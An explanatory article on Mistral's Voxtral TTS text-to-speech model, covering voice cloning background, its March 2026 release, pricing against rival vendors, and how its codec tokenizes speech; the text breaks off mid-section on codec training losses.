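# Voxtral TTS: Mistral's open-weight text-to-speech model of March 2026

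## Speech synthesis, voice cloning and Mistral before March 2026

Voxtral TTS is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. Mistral AI, an artificial-intelligence company in Paris, released it on 26 March 2026. The model has about four billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network learns during training) and supports nine languages. Mistral also advertised voice cloning, which generates new speech that sounds like a particular person, and said the recording of that person could be as short as three seconds. Anyone may download the parameters, but the downloaded model works only with a fixed set of voices. Customers who want to add a voice of their own have to use Mistral's platform, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026).

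### From text to tokens

Computers store sound as a waveform, a sequence of numbers that record air pressure from instant to instant. Speech models often work at 24,000 numbers per second, so ten seconds of speech takes 240,000, and at the usual 16-bit precision each number can have any of 65,536 values. A TTS system has to produce such a sequence from a line or two of text, which doesn't specify the speed, accent or mood of the reading.

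For years, most text-to-speech systems used two networks. The first turned phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The second, the vocoder, turned the spectrogram into a waveform. In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft, introduced VALL-E, which handles speech much as a language model handles text, as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. The tokens come from a codec, a pair of networks that compresses audio into tokens (the encoder) and rebuilds audio from them (the decoder). VALL-E's codec produces 75 frames per second and eight tokens per frame, each from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech therefore becomes 750 × 8 = 6,000 tokens, a fortieth of the number of samples in the waveform.

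Once speech is a sequence of tokens, a language model can predict it. VALL-E takes the phonemes *x* of the new text and the tokens *C̃* of a short recording, and models the probability *p*(*C* | *x*, *C̃*) of the output tokens *C*. One network generates the first token of every frame in order, each from the text and all the tokens before it, which also determines the length of the speech. A second network then generates the second token of all frames at once, then the third, and so on up to the eighth, which saves a lot of time. The first token carries coarse properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones add fine detail. The codec's decoder then converts the tokens into sound.

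This approach worked with messy data. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 speakers, using transcripts from speech-recognition software that contained errors. Earlier systems needed clean studio recordings and, according to Wang and colleagues, were trained on 600 hours or less.

Text-to-speech designs have since diverged. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (Ozkose, Kahraman and Haznedaroglu, 2026) compared several of them in October 2026. CosyVoice, from Alibaba, and Chatterbox, from Resemble AI, both use a language model to predict tokens and then produce the sound by flow matching, a method that moves random noise towards a realistic output in a few small steps. VoxCPM2, from OpenBMB, uses no discrete tokens. Voxtral TTS is closer to the first two. The paper *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg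 and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that predicts one token per frame, which mainly carries what is being said, while flow matching supplies the tokens that carry the sound of the voice.

### Cloning a voice from a short recording

Modern voice cloning relies mostly on the fact that a model trained to continue speech tends to continue it in the same voice. The user supplies reference audio, a short recording of the voice to imitate. An encoder turns the recording into tokens, the software passes them to the model with the new text, and the model continues from there. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (2025) describes the task this way, as speech continuation. The model's attention mechanism lets each new token draw on the acoustic properties of the recording, without changing the model's parameters. Researchers call this zero-shot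 cloning because the model imitates a voice from one short recording, without having been trained on that voice.

VALL-E could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. In tests on LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, listeners rated its likeness to the speaker 0.93 points higher than that of the best earlier zero-shot system, and its naturalness 0.12 points higher. Wang and colleagues also found that the output kept other features of the recording, such as room echo or anger in the speaker's voice. That can be useful, but it also means that the clone can reproduce flaws in the recording.

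The older way to copy a voice is to record one speaker for hours and train a model on the recordings until it reproduces that speaker. Vendors still sell a lighter version of this method alongside a faster one. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, the company's "instant" clones use the customer's recording only as a guide during generation, while its "professional" clones involve retraining the model, for which it recommends about 30 minutes of good audio. Microsoft's "personal voice" requires one minute of speech and less than five seconds of processing, while its "professional voice" requires 30 minutes to three hours of speech and roughly 20 to 40 hours of computing.

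It is not obvious that the extra work produces a better likeness. ElevenLabs describes its professional clones as substantially better and more consistent, and warns that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the text calls for strong emotion. But it reserves professional cloning for its more expensive plans and gives no measurements with its explanation. Ozkose and colleagues ran a narrower test, using a Turkish speaker with 20 hours of recordings. They trained VITS, a conventional model that cannot clone, on all 20 hours. They also fine-tuned two newer models (trained them further) on 2,000 hours from 22 speakers, including this one. The zero-shot systems got a single nine-second clip. Software then scored how close each output was to the real voice, with 1 as a perfect match.

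| System | Material from the speaker | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | 0.894 |
| VoxCPM2 | 9-second clip | 0.881 |
| CosyVoice | 20 hours, within 2,000 hours of fine-tuning | 0.878 |
| VITS | 20 hours | 0.875 |
| Chatterbox | 9-second clip | 0.873 |
| OmniVoice | 9-second clip | 0.870 |
| OmniVoice | 20 hours, within 2,000 hours of fine-tuning | 0.843 |

Nine seconds of audio did about as well as 20 hours, and OmniVoice, a model from Xiaomi, scored worse after fine-tuning than before. The test used one speaker, 300 sentences and no human listeners, so the ranking of systems with such close scores means little. The score also measures identity but not emotional range, which ElevenLabs says is what retraining improves. Still, given these figures, a recognisable copy of a voice probably doesn't require hours of recordings.

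Many TTS products also come with preset voices, ready-made voices that need no recording from the user at all.

### Open weights, open source and paid interfaces

A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download its parameters, also called weights, under whatever licence the developer sets. "Open source" has a stricter meaning, though people often use the term for any open-weight model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0 of that definition requires the developer to provide the code for training and running the system, along with enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use the system for any purpose.

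Releasing the weights alone doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a licence that bars commercial use, such as Voxtral TTS's. People often use "open source" more loosely, though. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called the new model open source in an interview with VentureBeat (2026).

A developer can instead keep the weights private and run the model on its own servers. Customers send text through an application programming interface (API), receive audio and pay by volume or by subscription. For customers, the main difference is control. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people who run open weights on their own machines need not share any data with the developer, which matters in fields like healthcare and finance. It adds that the developer is then less able to monitor use and misuse. Relying on an API also ties customers to the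 vendor. ElevenLabs, for example, does not let customers export the voices they have cloned or use them elsewhere.

### Delay and speed

Two numbers describe how fast a TTS system is. Time to first audio is the delay between sending the text and hearing the first sound. The real-time factor (RTF) is the computing time divided by the length of the audio produced. If the RTF is above 1, the system generates speech more slowly than it plays, so someone listening as it is generated would hear gaps. In Mistral's own test on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, Liu and colleagues gave Voxtral TTS a 500-character text and measured a time to first audio of 70 milliseconds and an RTF of 0.103, which means that ten seconds of speech took about one second to compute.

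A system can do well on one number and worse on the other. For its hosted model DragonV2.1, Microsoft lists an RTF below 0.05, better than Mistral's figure, and a delay of up to 300 milliseconds, which is potentially a good deal longer. (The two companies did not test on the same footing, so this is no ranking.)

For an audiobook, only the RTF really matters. A system with an RTF of 0.1 that delivers nothing until the whole file is ready takes six minutes to produce a one-hour chapter, and the wait doesn't affect the listener. On the phone, the same behaviour would be useless because the caller hears every delay as silence. TTS also adds its delay to the time software takes to recognise what the caller said and the time a language model takes to write a reply. VentureBeat's reporter put the tolerance for a text chatbot at two or three seconds and argued that a voice agent, a program that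 holds spoken conversations, cannot take that long. The article offers no measurement to support this, though the claim seems plausible.

### Mistral's speech models from July 2025 to February 2026

Mistral became known for its language models, several of which it published as open weights. It moved into speech on 15 July 2025 with Voxtral Small (24.3 billion parameters) and Voxtral Mini (4.7 billion), according to Slator's *Mistral Debuts Open-Source Voxtral for AI Speech Translation and Transcription* (2025). Both were released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. They accept recordings of up to 40 minutes, which they can transcribe, translate, summarise or answer questions about.

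The answers come only as text, because neither model has a component that generates sound. *Voxtral* (2025), Mistral's paper on the two models, describes an audio encoder that processes the speech, an adapter that shortens the result, and a language model that writes the reply. The researchers did use a TTS engine to turn written test questions and training prompts into audio. Models whose spoken training questions were all synthetic performed poorly with real people, especially people with accents, and sometimes transcribed a question instead of answering it. Mistral's team therefore added questions from real recordings.

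On 4 February 2026 the company followed with Voxtral Transcribe 2, a pair of transcription models for 13 languages (Mistral AI, *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound*, 2026). Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 handles finished recordings, labels who is speaking and costs $0.003 per minute. Mistral did not publish its weights, and The Decoder listed the company's own services as the only way to use it. Voxtral Realtime transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking, and Mistral published its weights under Apache 2.0.

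The second model matters more for phone conversations because it can transcribe speech with a short delay. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) gives results for several delays, which the user can choose among. With a delay of 480 milliseconds, the model got 8.72% of words wrong on FLEURS, a multilingual test set, compared with 8.23% for Whisper, a widely used model that needs the whole recording first. With a delay of 960 milliseconds, its error rate fell to 7.70%. The part of the model that writes text started from Ministral 3B, a small Mistral language model that the company later also used as the base of Voxtral TTS.

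By February 2026, a developer could use Mistral's models for two of the three parts of a voice agent, speech recognition and reply generation, but text-to-speech (TTS) had to come from another provider. Mistral's announcement suggested connecting Voxtral Realtime to "your LLM and TTS pipeline".

### The market in early 2026

In early 2026, most businesses that wanted a synthetic voice paid a vendor for access to one. ElevenLabs was the usual point of comparison for quality. It did not release its weights, and it charged from about $5 a month to more than $1,300 for business plans, according to VentureBeat in March 2026. OpenAI and Deepgram also sold access to voices, and Google was expanding its own range. VentureBeat described every major competitor of Mistral as a proprietary business, which is fair for the large vendors but leaves out many downloadable models. In December 2025, *Training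 Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) used three large TTS models, XTTS-v2, CosyVoice2 and ChatTTS, to produce training speech. XTTS and the CosyVoice family can both clone a voice without retraining. So can Chatterbox, which Resemble AI released in 2025; it has only half a billion parameters, and its multilingual version covers 23 languages. Mistral promoted Voxtral TTS as the first open-weight model of "frontier" quality for businesses, which was a claim about how good it sounded, since people could already clone voices with downloadable models.

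## The release of 26 March 2026: the offer, the price and the competitors

With Voxtral TTS, Mistral could supply the last part of a voice agent itself. Mistral's announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), is dated 23 March, but press reports such as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) put the release on 26 March.

### What Mistral offered

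The four-billion-parameter model speaks English, French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic. Mistral promised that a cloned voice would reproduce the speaker's accent, intonation and hesitations. Accounts differ on how short the recording used for cloning can be. The announcement advertises three seconds but later gives a range of 5 to 25 seconds. VentureBeat's reporter wrote five seconds, and *Voxtral TTS* gives a range of 3 to 30 seconds. Three seconds is probably the shortest recording that works rather than the length Mistral would recommend, since the company used ten seconds in its own speed tests.

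At launch, Mistral Studio, the company's website for developers, had preset voices in American English, British English and French. The downloadable version comes with 20 preset voices, according to Mistral's download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. The model generates up to two minutes of audio at a time, and Mistral's API joins pieces together for longer texts.

Developers could use Voxtral TTS through Mistral's API for $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text. Anyone could try it in Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, or in Mistral Studio, with a preset voice or a recording of their own. Users could also download the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for non-commercial use and with preset voices only.

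Accounts of the launch also differ on speed. Mistral announced a time to first audio of 70 milliseconds and a real-time factor of "≈9.7x", while VentureBeat reported 90 milliseconds and about six times real time. Mistral's figure is the inverse of the paper's real-time factor of 0.103 (1 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 9.7), so a higher number means faster generation.

VentureBeat's speed figures fall between two results that *Voxtral TTS* reports from the same Nvidia H200. The model first had a delay of 133 milliseconds and ran at about four times real time. The researchers then recorded the flow-matching step as a fixed sequence of operations, which the processor can replay without waiting for instructions from the software. This cut the delay to 70 milliseconds and raised the speed to 9.7 times real time. The article's win rates from Mistral's listening tests also differ a little from the paper's, so perhaps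 Mistral briefed the press with results from an earlier version. The 70-millisecond figure applies to a single request on an otherwise idle processor. With 32 requests at once, the delay rose to 552 milliseconds, and the delay in a busy call centre would be closer to that.

### A customer call, step by step

Mistral puts customer support first in its list of uses, which also includes sales, banking, public services, in-car systems and live translation. Stock also had personal assistants in mind, and described someone who starts planning a holiday on a computer and later asks for an update by voice on the way to work.

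The announcement includes a sample reply from a support agent to a customer who has found an unexpected charge on their account. With Mistral's own models, such a call would go roughly like this:

1. The customer explains the problem. Voxtral Realtime transcribes the words, about half a second behind the speaker.
2. A language model receives the transcript, looks up the account and finds that the charge is a temporary hold for an upgrade the customer requested. It writes a reply that explains this and offers to cancel the hold.
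3. Voxtral TTS turns the reply into speech and starts sending audio while it is still generating the rest.
4. The customer answers, and the process starts again.

Mistral's sample reply is about 350 characters long, or roughly half a minute of speech. It contains the line "Let me pull up your account details. Ah, yes." In a real call, the language model would need those details before it could write the next sentence, so the pause and the "Ah, yes" would be simulated.

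Only text passes between the three models, so the language model can't detect that the customer is angry or in a hurry unless the words show it. Stock told VentureBeat that Mistral wanted to build a single model that would take in the customer's tone directly, and described this as a later step.

Live translation uses the same chain, with a translation in place of the reply. Slator reported that in a demonstration on 2 April, Mistral used its real-time transcription model to turn a speaker's words into text, Mistral Large to translate the text, and Voxtral TTS to read the translation aloud.

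### Speaking one language with a voice recorded in another

Voxtral TTS can read a text in one language using a voice recorded in another, although Mistral did not train it specifically to do so. This is useful for translation because the output can sound like the original speaker. In the announcement's example, a French recording and an English text produce English speech with a French accent. Stock told VentureBeat that, given ten seconds of his own French-accented voice and a German text, the model produces German speech that sounds like him, including the accent.

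The accent carries over because the model continues from the reference audio. The text supplies the words but not the accent, since an English sentence is spelled the same whoever reads it. The recording contains the accent along with everything else about the voice. Training probably reinforces the effect. *Voxtral TTS* describes each training example as a voice recording, the transcript of a second recording, and the second recording itself, which the model has to reproduce. If both recordings come from the same person, as they normally would in this kind of training, they share an accent, so training never requires the model to separate a voice from its accent.

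Whether this is a good thing depends on the job. A listener at a translated meeting may well prefer to hear the speaker's accent, but a company that wants its French spokesperson to sound like a native in a German advertisement would do better with a recording of a German speaker.

### What a minute of speech costs

Mistral charges by the character, so the price of a minute of speech depends on how fast the voice talks. In the speed test in *Voxtral TTS*, the H200 processed 119 characters per second and took 0.103 seconds to compute each second of speech, so one second of speech covered about 119 × 0.103 ≈ 12 characters. A minute is then about 740 characters, which costs roughly 1.2 cents at $0.016 per 1,000 characters. An hour costs about 70 cents, and the half-minute reply about the unexpected charge costs just over half a cent. ElevenLabs assumes a faster 1,000 characters per minute in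 its price list, and at that rate Voxtral TTS would cost 1.6 cents a minute.

OODA Loop's *Mistral releases a new open source model for speech generation* quotes Stock telling TechCrunch that the cost was "a fraction of anything else on the market". This was true compared with ElevenLabs, whose *API Pricing*, a price list from before the release, offered 200 minutes of the fast Flash v2.5 model or 100 minutes of Multilingual v2 for $22 a month, equivalent to 11 or 22 cents a minute. It was roughly true compared with Deepgram, which had charged $0.030 per 1,000 characters for its Aura-2 model since launching it in April 2025. But OpenAI's *TTS-1* cost $15 per million characters, slightly less than Mistral's model, though OpenAI rated its performance as only "average". OpenAI's newer speech model cost $0.60 per million tokens of text input and $12 per million tokens of audio output, according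 to OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini TTS*. OpenAI estimated that this came to about 1.5 cents a minute, according to the blog post *OpenAI TTS cost* (2025), so its price was about the same as Mistral's.

| Model | Price per 1,000 characters around the release | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | $0.22 | $0.08 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $0.11 | $0.04 |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | $0.030 | $0.030 |
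| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $0.030 | closing in January 2027 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | $0.015 | closing in January 2027 |

ElevenLabs has since become much cheaper. Mulliner announced in *We’ve lowered API & Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go* that the price of Flash on the $22 plan would fall from $0.11 to $0.05, and by November ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed it at $0.04. Mulliner's post is undated, but CostBench's *ElevenLabs Price History* (2026), which stores copies of the company's price page, shows the top plan at $1,320 a month on 4 March and $990 on 16 June, and VentureBeat still reported more than $1,300 in its article on the release. The cut therefore probably came after Voxtral TTS, but Mulliner doesn't mention Mistral, and a growing company has other reasons to lower its prices.

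List prices also overstate what large customers pay. In an earlier post, *We’ve reduced our costs, and we’re sharing the savings with you*, ElevenLabs offered its Turbo models to customers with very high volumes for as little as $15 per million characters. That is below Mistral's list price, so a big call-centre operator may never have faced the sevenfold difference that a small developer saw.

OpenAI is leaving this part of the market. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down both TTS-1 models and GPT-4o mini TTS on 6 January 2027, and recommended gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, which also accepts speech as input. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, that model costs $20 per million audio tokens of output. If it uses as many tokens per minute as GPT-4o mini TTS, the price of a minute of speech will rise from about 1.5 cents to 2.5 cents.

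Vendors increasingly sell the whole conversation at one price. Deepgram's *Pricing* lists a voice agent, with transcription, language model and speech, at 7.5 cents per minute of connection, or 5.6 cents if the customer brings their own TTS. If the agent talks for half of the call, speech at Mistral's price would add about 0.6 cents per minute, for a total of 6.2 cents. The customer would make a fairly modest saving of 1.3 cents a minute, or about 17%, and would have a second supplier to manage.

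### Owning the voice or renting it

Mistral's other argument was control. In the interview with VentureBeat, Stock argued that a company should be able to hold its own voice model, adapt it and run it on its own machines. The privacy advantage of open weights matters more for speech than for text, because recordings of customers reveal who they are and often what mood they are in. With open weights, Stock said, Mistral could hand over the model and help customise it, and after that "We don't see the data. We see nothing." VentureBeat's reporter added that the EU buys more than 80% of its digital services from foreign providers, most of them American, and that Mistral presents itself as the European alternative. Mistral would earn money from customisation, hosting and the rest of its platform.

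The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't hold for the public download. A bank can't use that version commercially or add its own voice to it. To run the model itself, the bank would have to negotiate a separate agreement with Mistral. Stock's remarks suggest this is possible, but the announcement gives no price. If the bank uses the API instead, its text and reference recordings go to an outside provider, as they would with ElevenLabs.

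Customers can also keep their data in-house without choosing Mistral. Deepgram lets customers on its Enterprise plan run its software on their own Nvidia hardware, and it already offered this for Aura-2 in 2025. They can't freely modify the model, but this arrangement may satisfy a compliance department that mainly cares where the recordings go. Deepgram also has a separate European service that keeps processing within the EU. Its newer Flux TTS, which costs $0.045 per 1,000 characters, handles interruptions, a common problem on phone calls. When a caller interrupts, the server reports how much of the reply the caller heard so the agent can continue from the right place, according to Deepgram's *Text to speech API*.

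ElevenLabs' Flash model covers 32 languages, v3 more than 70 and the new v4 more than 90, while Voxtral TTS covers nine. A company could not have used Voxtral TTS to speak to its customers in Polish or Japanese. According to Stripe, its payment provider, ElevenLabs also runs a marketplace where voice actors license their voices and are paid when customers use them. Businesses can therefore get distinctive voices legally without having to find and record anyone.

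Customers of ElevenLabs and OpenAI can also use written directions to control how the speech sounds. ElevenLabs' v3 and v4 accept tags in the text, and OpenAI's *Text to speech* explains how to request an accent, a whisper or a cheerful tone in plain words. Voxtral TTS accepts neither tags nor instructions, so a user who wants an angry reading has to supply a recording in which the speaker sounds angry, or hope that the model infers the anger from the text. OpenAI is much stricter about cloning, however. Only customers it has approved can create custom voices from recordings, and the speaker must first read out a set statement of consent.

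## How the codec turns a voice into tokens

Voxtral TTS uses Voxtral Codec, a network of about 300 million parameters that Mistral trained from scratch. The codec's encoder, which Mistral left out of the public download, turns the recording to be imitated into tokens, and its decoder turns tokens into speech. The language model between them handles only tokens, so any detail of the voice missing from the tokens can appear in the clone only by chance.

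### From 24,000 samples to 12.5 frames

The encoder takes mono audio at 24,000 samples per second and cuts it into patches of 240 samples, which gives 100 frames per second. A convolution, an operation that computes each output from a few neighbouring inputs, then combines each patch with the six before it to produce 1,024 numbers per frame.

The frames then pass through four blocks, each with two transformer layers, which let a frame draw on other frames, and another convolution. In each of the first three blocks, the convolution halves the number of frames. In the fourth, it leaves the number of frames unchanged and reduces each frame from 1,024 numbers to 292.

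| Stage | Frames per second | Numbers per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of the waveform | 100 | 240 |
| After the first convolution | 100 | 1,024 |
| After block 1 | 50 | 1,024 |
| After block 2 | 25 | 1,024 |
| After block 3 | 12.5 | 1,024 |
| After block 4 | 12.5 | 292 |
| Tokens | 12.5 | 37 |

A frame at the end covers 80 milliseconds, or 1,920 samples, which is shorter than most syllables.

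Each transformer layer uses only current and past audio, within a short window. The window is 16 frames in the first block and 8, 4 and 2 in the later ones. Because the frames get longer as the windows shrink, each window covers the same 160 milliseconds. The decoder runs the same steps in reverse and also uses no future audio, so it can start producing sound before the language model has finished the sentence.

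Mistral took the patches and several other ideas from a codec by Stability AI. In *Scaling Transformers for Low-Bitrate High-Quality Speech Coding*, Parker, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) argued that in speech systems with billions of parameters, usually only a tiny fraction are in the codec, so the codec could be much bigger. Theirs had about 950 million parameters, three times as many as Mistral's.

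### Two ways to round

The 292 numbers can take any value, but a token has to come from a fixed list, so Voxtral Codec rounds them. It splits them into 256 semantic and 36 acoustic numbers and rounds the two groups by different methods.

For the semantic numbers it uses vector quantization, which replaces a whole vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Take a codebook with four entries of two numbers each:

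- entry 1: (0.1, 0.9)
- entry 2: (0.7, 0.2)
- entry 3: (−0.5, 0.4)
- entry 4: (0.6, −0.8)

If the encoder produces (0.8, 0.3), the nearest entry is the second, about 0.14 away. The token is "2", and the decoder receives (0.7, 0.2) instead. Voxtral Codec does the same with 8,192 entries of 256 numbers each, so the 256 semantic numbers become one semantic token.

The acoustic numbers go through finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which has no learned list. FSQ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of a few evenly spaced levels. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three numbers, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1. The vector (0.8, −0.2, −0.6) would become (1, 0, −1), one of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results.

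Voxtral Codec uses 21 levels, so the steps are 0.1 wide. With that many levels, Parker and colleagues' rounding formula becomes

*Q*(*x*) = ⌊10 (tanh *x* + 1) + ½⌋ / 10 − 1

where tanh is the function that does the squeezing and the half brackets mean rounding down. In other words, the formula rounds tanh *x* to the nearest tenth. For *x* = 0.5, tanh *x* is about 0.462 and the result is 0.5. Each of the 36 numbers becomes its own acoustic token with 21 possible values.

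*Voxtral TTS* doesn't explain why the codec uses both a codebook and rounding, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Thirty-six numbers with 21 levels each allow 21³⁶ combinations, about 4 × 10⁴⁷, and no codebook could list them all. For the semantic part, Mistral wanted a single token that a language model could pick from a list, which rounding 256 numbers separately can't provide.

Another weakness of large codebooks is that many of their entries go unused. In Mentzer and colleagues' image-generation test, the system with vector quantization used 81% of its codebook and the one with FSQ used all of its combinations, but the images were about equally good.

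Rounding also makes training harder. A network learns from how the error responds to small changes in its numbers, and a small change usually leaves a rounded number unchanged. The standard workaround is to round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing the corrections. Parker and colleagues got better results by alternating this with random noise, which imitates the rounding error without rounding. Mistral applies FSQ to half of the training samples, adds noise to a quarter and leaves the last quarter unchanged. The noise has a magnitude of 1/21, or about 0.048, close to the maximum error of 0.05 from rounding to the nearest tenth.

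### Bits, frames and tokens

A choice among 8,192 entries takes log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits, and a choice among 21 levels takes log₂ 21 ≈ 4.39 bits. The bitrate is therefore

12.5 × (13 + 36 × 4.39) ≈ 2,140 bits per second, or 2.14 kbps.

Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second, about 180 times as much as the compressed tokens. Acoustic tokens account for 92% of the compressed total. The semantic tokens, which are meant to record what someone says, take up the rest, about 160 bits per second.

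Three seconds of reference audio make 37.5 frames, so the encoder has to drop the last half-frame or pad it. With padding, there are 38 frames and 38 × 37 = 1,406 tokens. These tokens take up about 800 bytes, as much as 800 characters of plain English text, and are all the model receives about the person it is supposed to imitate. A 30-second reference, the longest in the range Mistral's paper gives, has 375 frames and 13,875 tokens.

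VALL-E's codec would turn the same three seconds into 1,800 tokens, which isn't very different, but it spreads them over 225 frames. A language model that generates speech frame by frame has to take a step for each frame, so Voxtral's low frame rate probably matters more for speed than its low bitrate does.

### Learning from a speech recogniser

Mistral added a training target from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to make the semantic token carry words. If Mistral had trained the codec only to rebuild audio, the token would have carried whatever helped most with that. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

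Whisper has an encoder that processes the sound and a text decoder that produces the transcript one text token at a time, where a text token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, the text decoder computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it picks the next piece of text. Mistral trains the semantic part of the codec to match these hidden states, a technique called distillation. It works like this:

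1. Whisper, whose parameters stay fixed, transcribes the training clip. This gives one hidden state *h*(*l*) for each text token *l*.
2. The codec produces one semantic vector for each frame *f*, after vector quantization. A simple linear layer converts it to the length of Whisper's hidden states, which gives *z*(*f*).
3. The two sequences have different lengths. *Moshi* (2024), a paper on a spoken-dialogue model, puts English speech at three to four text tokens per second, so each text token corresponds to roughly three or four frames. A table of weights *A*(*l*, *f*) records how strongly each frame belongs to each text token.
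4. For each text token, the training software adds up the frames using these weights: *z̃*(*l*) = Σ *A*(*l*, *f*) *z*(*f*).
5. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between *z̃*(*l*) and *h*(*l*).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which differ only in length, and 0 for vectors at right angles. The loss would be zero if every combined vector pointed in the same direction as its hidden state.

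The weights in step 3 also come from Whisper. As Whisper produces each text token, its attention mechanism gives more weight to some parts of the audio than to others, and in some parts of the network these weights closely follow the timing of the words. Mistral selects those parts, smooths and averages their weights, and stretches the result to 12.5 frames per second. If a word covers four frames with weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the two middle frames count most in the comparison, but the outer two still count a little. Researchers call this a soft alignment, and it is useful because spoken words have no sharp boundaries.

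With this method, Mistral doesn't need human transcripts or separate software to find where each word begins. Mistral could have trained the codec to predict Whisper's transcript directly, but *Voxtral TTS* argues that the hidden states contain more information, such as how confident Whisper is and which words sound alike. The codec needs Whisper only during training.

### Why a recogniser, and how semantic is the result?

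Earlier codecs mostly learned their semantic tokens from self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts of them. Mimi, the Moshi model's codec, uses one called WavLM. According to *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), researchers regard WavLM's features as "semantic" because they help with many kinds of speech analysis but not with generating audio, which is a loose reason for the name. Mistral objects that such features are more phonetic than semantic, meaning they capture the sound of words more than their meaning.

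The study that Mistral cites for this is only partly relevant. *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) found that the features carry plenty of information about speech sounds, but it didn't test word meaning. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) supports Mistral much better. It compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that mean nearly the same, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every layer of every model tested, including WavLM, the words that sounded alike had more similar features. Words with similar meanings were still closer than random pairs, so the features did carry some information about meaning.

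Mistral supports the claim that a recogniser makes a better teacher by citing *STAB* (Vashishth, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of speech tokenizers, which turn speech into tokens. Three of these tokenizers came from the same family of speech models. Vashishth and colleagues trained a language model on the tokens from each and measured how well it transcribed speech and identified speakers.

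| Training of the tokenizer | Words wrong in transcription | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 49.3% | 53.0% |
| With speech recognition added | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| With speech recognition and audio reconstruction added | 16.5% | 24.6% |

Training on speech recognition made the tokens much better at encoding words and much worse at encoding the speaker's identity. This suits Voxtral TTS, because 36 other tokens can encode the voice. Some of the difference may come from quantization, since the first tokenizer used a different method that left more than half of its vocabulary unused.

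The last row is the closest to Voxtral Codec, whose semantic token also has to help rebuild the audio. In Google's test, adding this requirement brought some of the speaker's identity back into the tokens. So Mistral's semantic token probably carries a little of the voice too, though no one seems to have measured it.

Neither result shows that the token carries meaning. In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the word-pair test on four codecs, including Mimi and Xiaomi's MiMo, which was trained on speech recognition as well as reconstruction. All four carried more phonetic than semantic information. They also measured how closely the structure of the speech tokens matched that of the corresponding text tokens, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122, only 0.087 and 0.054 above their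 scores with randomly shuffled pairs. So MiMo's tokens had little to do with meaning, even though it was trained on speech recognition.

Voxtral Codec wasn't among the four. It may do somewhat better, because its target is the last layer of Whisper's text decoder, which is about as close to written words as a speech recogniser gets. But a recogniser has to distinguish "accept" from "except", and has much less need to treat "big" and "large" as similar. "Semantic" is therefore best understood here as referring to which words are spoken, and "linguistic" would have been a better name. This hardly matters for text-to-speech, because the text already determines what the sentence means.

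Acoustic tokens can also carry phonetic information. When Shi and colleagues removed Mimi's semantic token, the remaining tokens still carried a good deal of it. The same is likely true of Mistral's acoustic tokens, since the sound of a voice and the sound of a vowel are hard to separate.

*Comprehend and Talk* (2025) had already described a codec, S3Codec, that distils Whisper into a semantic token and keeps that token separate from the acoustic ones. The separation comes from Mimi. In an earlier version of Mimi, the acoustic tokens encoded whatever error the semantic token left, so making the semantic token better at capturing words made the audio worse. When the Moshi team produced the two in parallel instead, listeners' ratings of the audio rose from 57.8 to 64.0 out of 100, and the semantic token got only slightly worse at telling similar sounds apart (8.1% errors, up from 6.5%).

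### Training the codec to sound right

To train the rest of the codec, Mistral uses two reconstruction losses, which penalise differences between the rebuilt audio and the original. One adds up the differences between the waveforms, sample by sample, and the other does the same for their spectrograms. These differences don't correspond well to what people hear. For example, a rebuilt waveform that lags by a fraction of a millisecond sounds identical, even though nearly every sample differs from the original.

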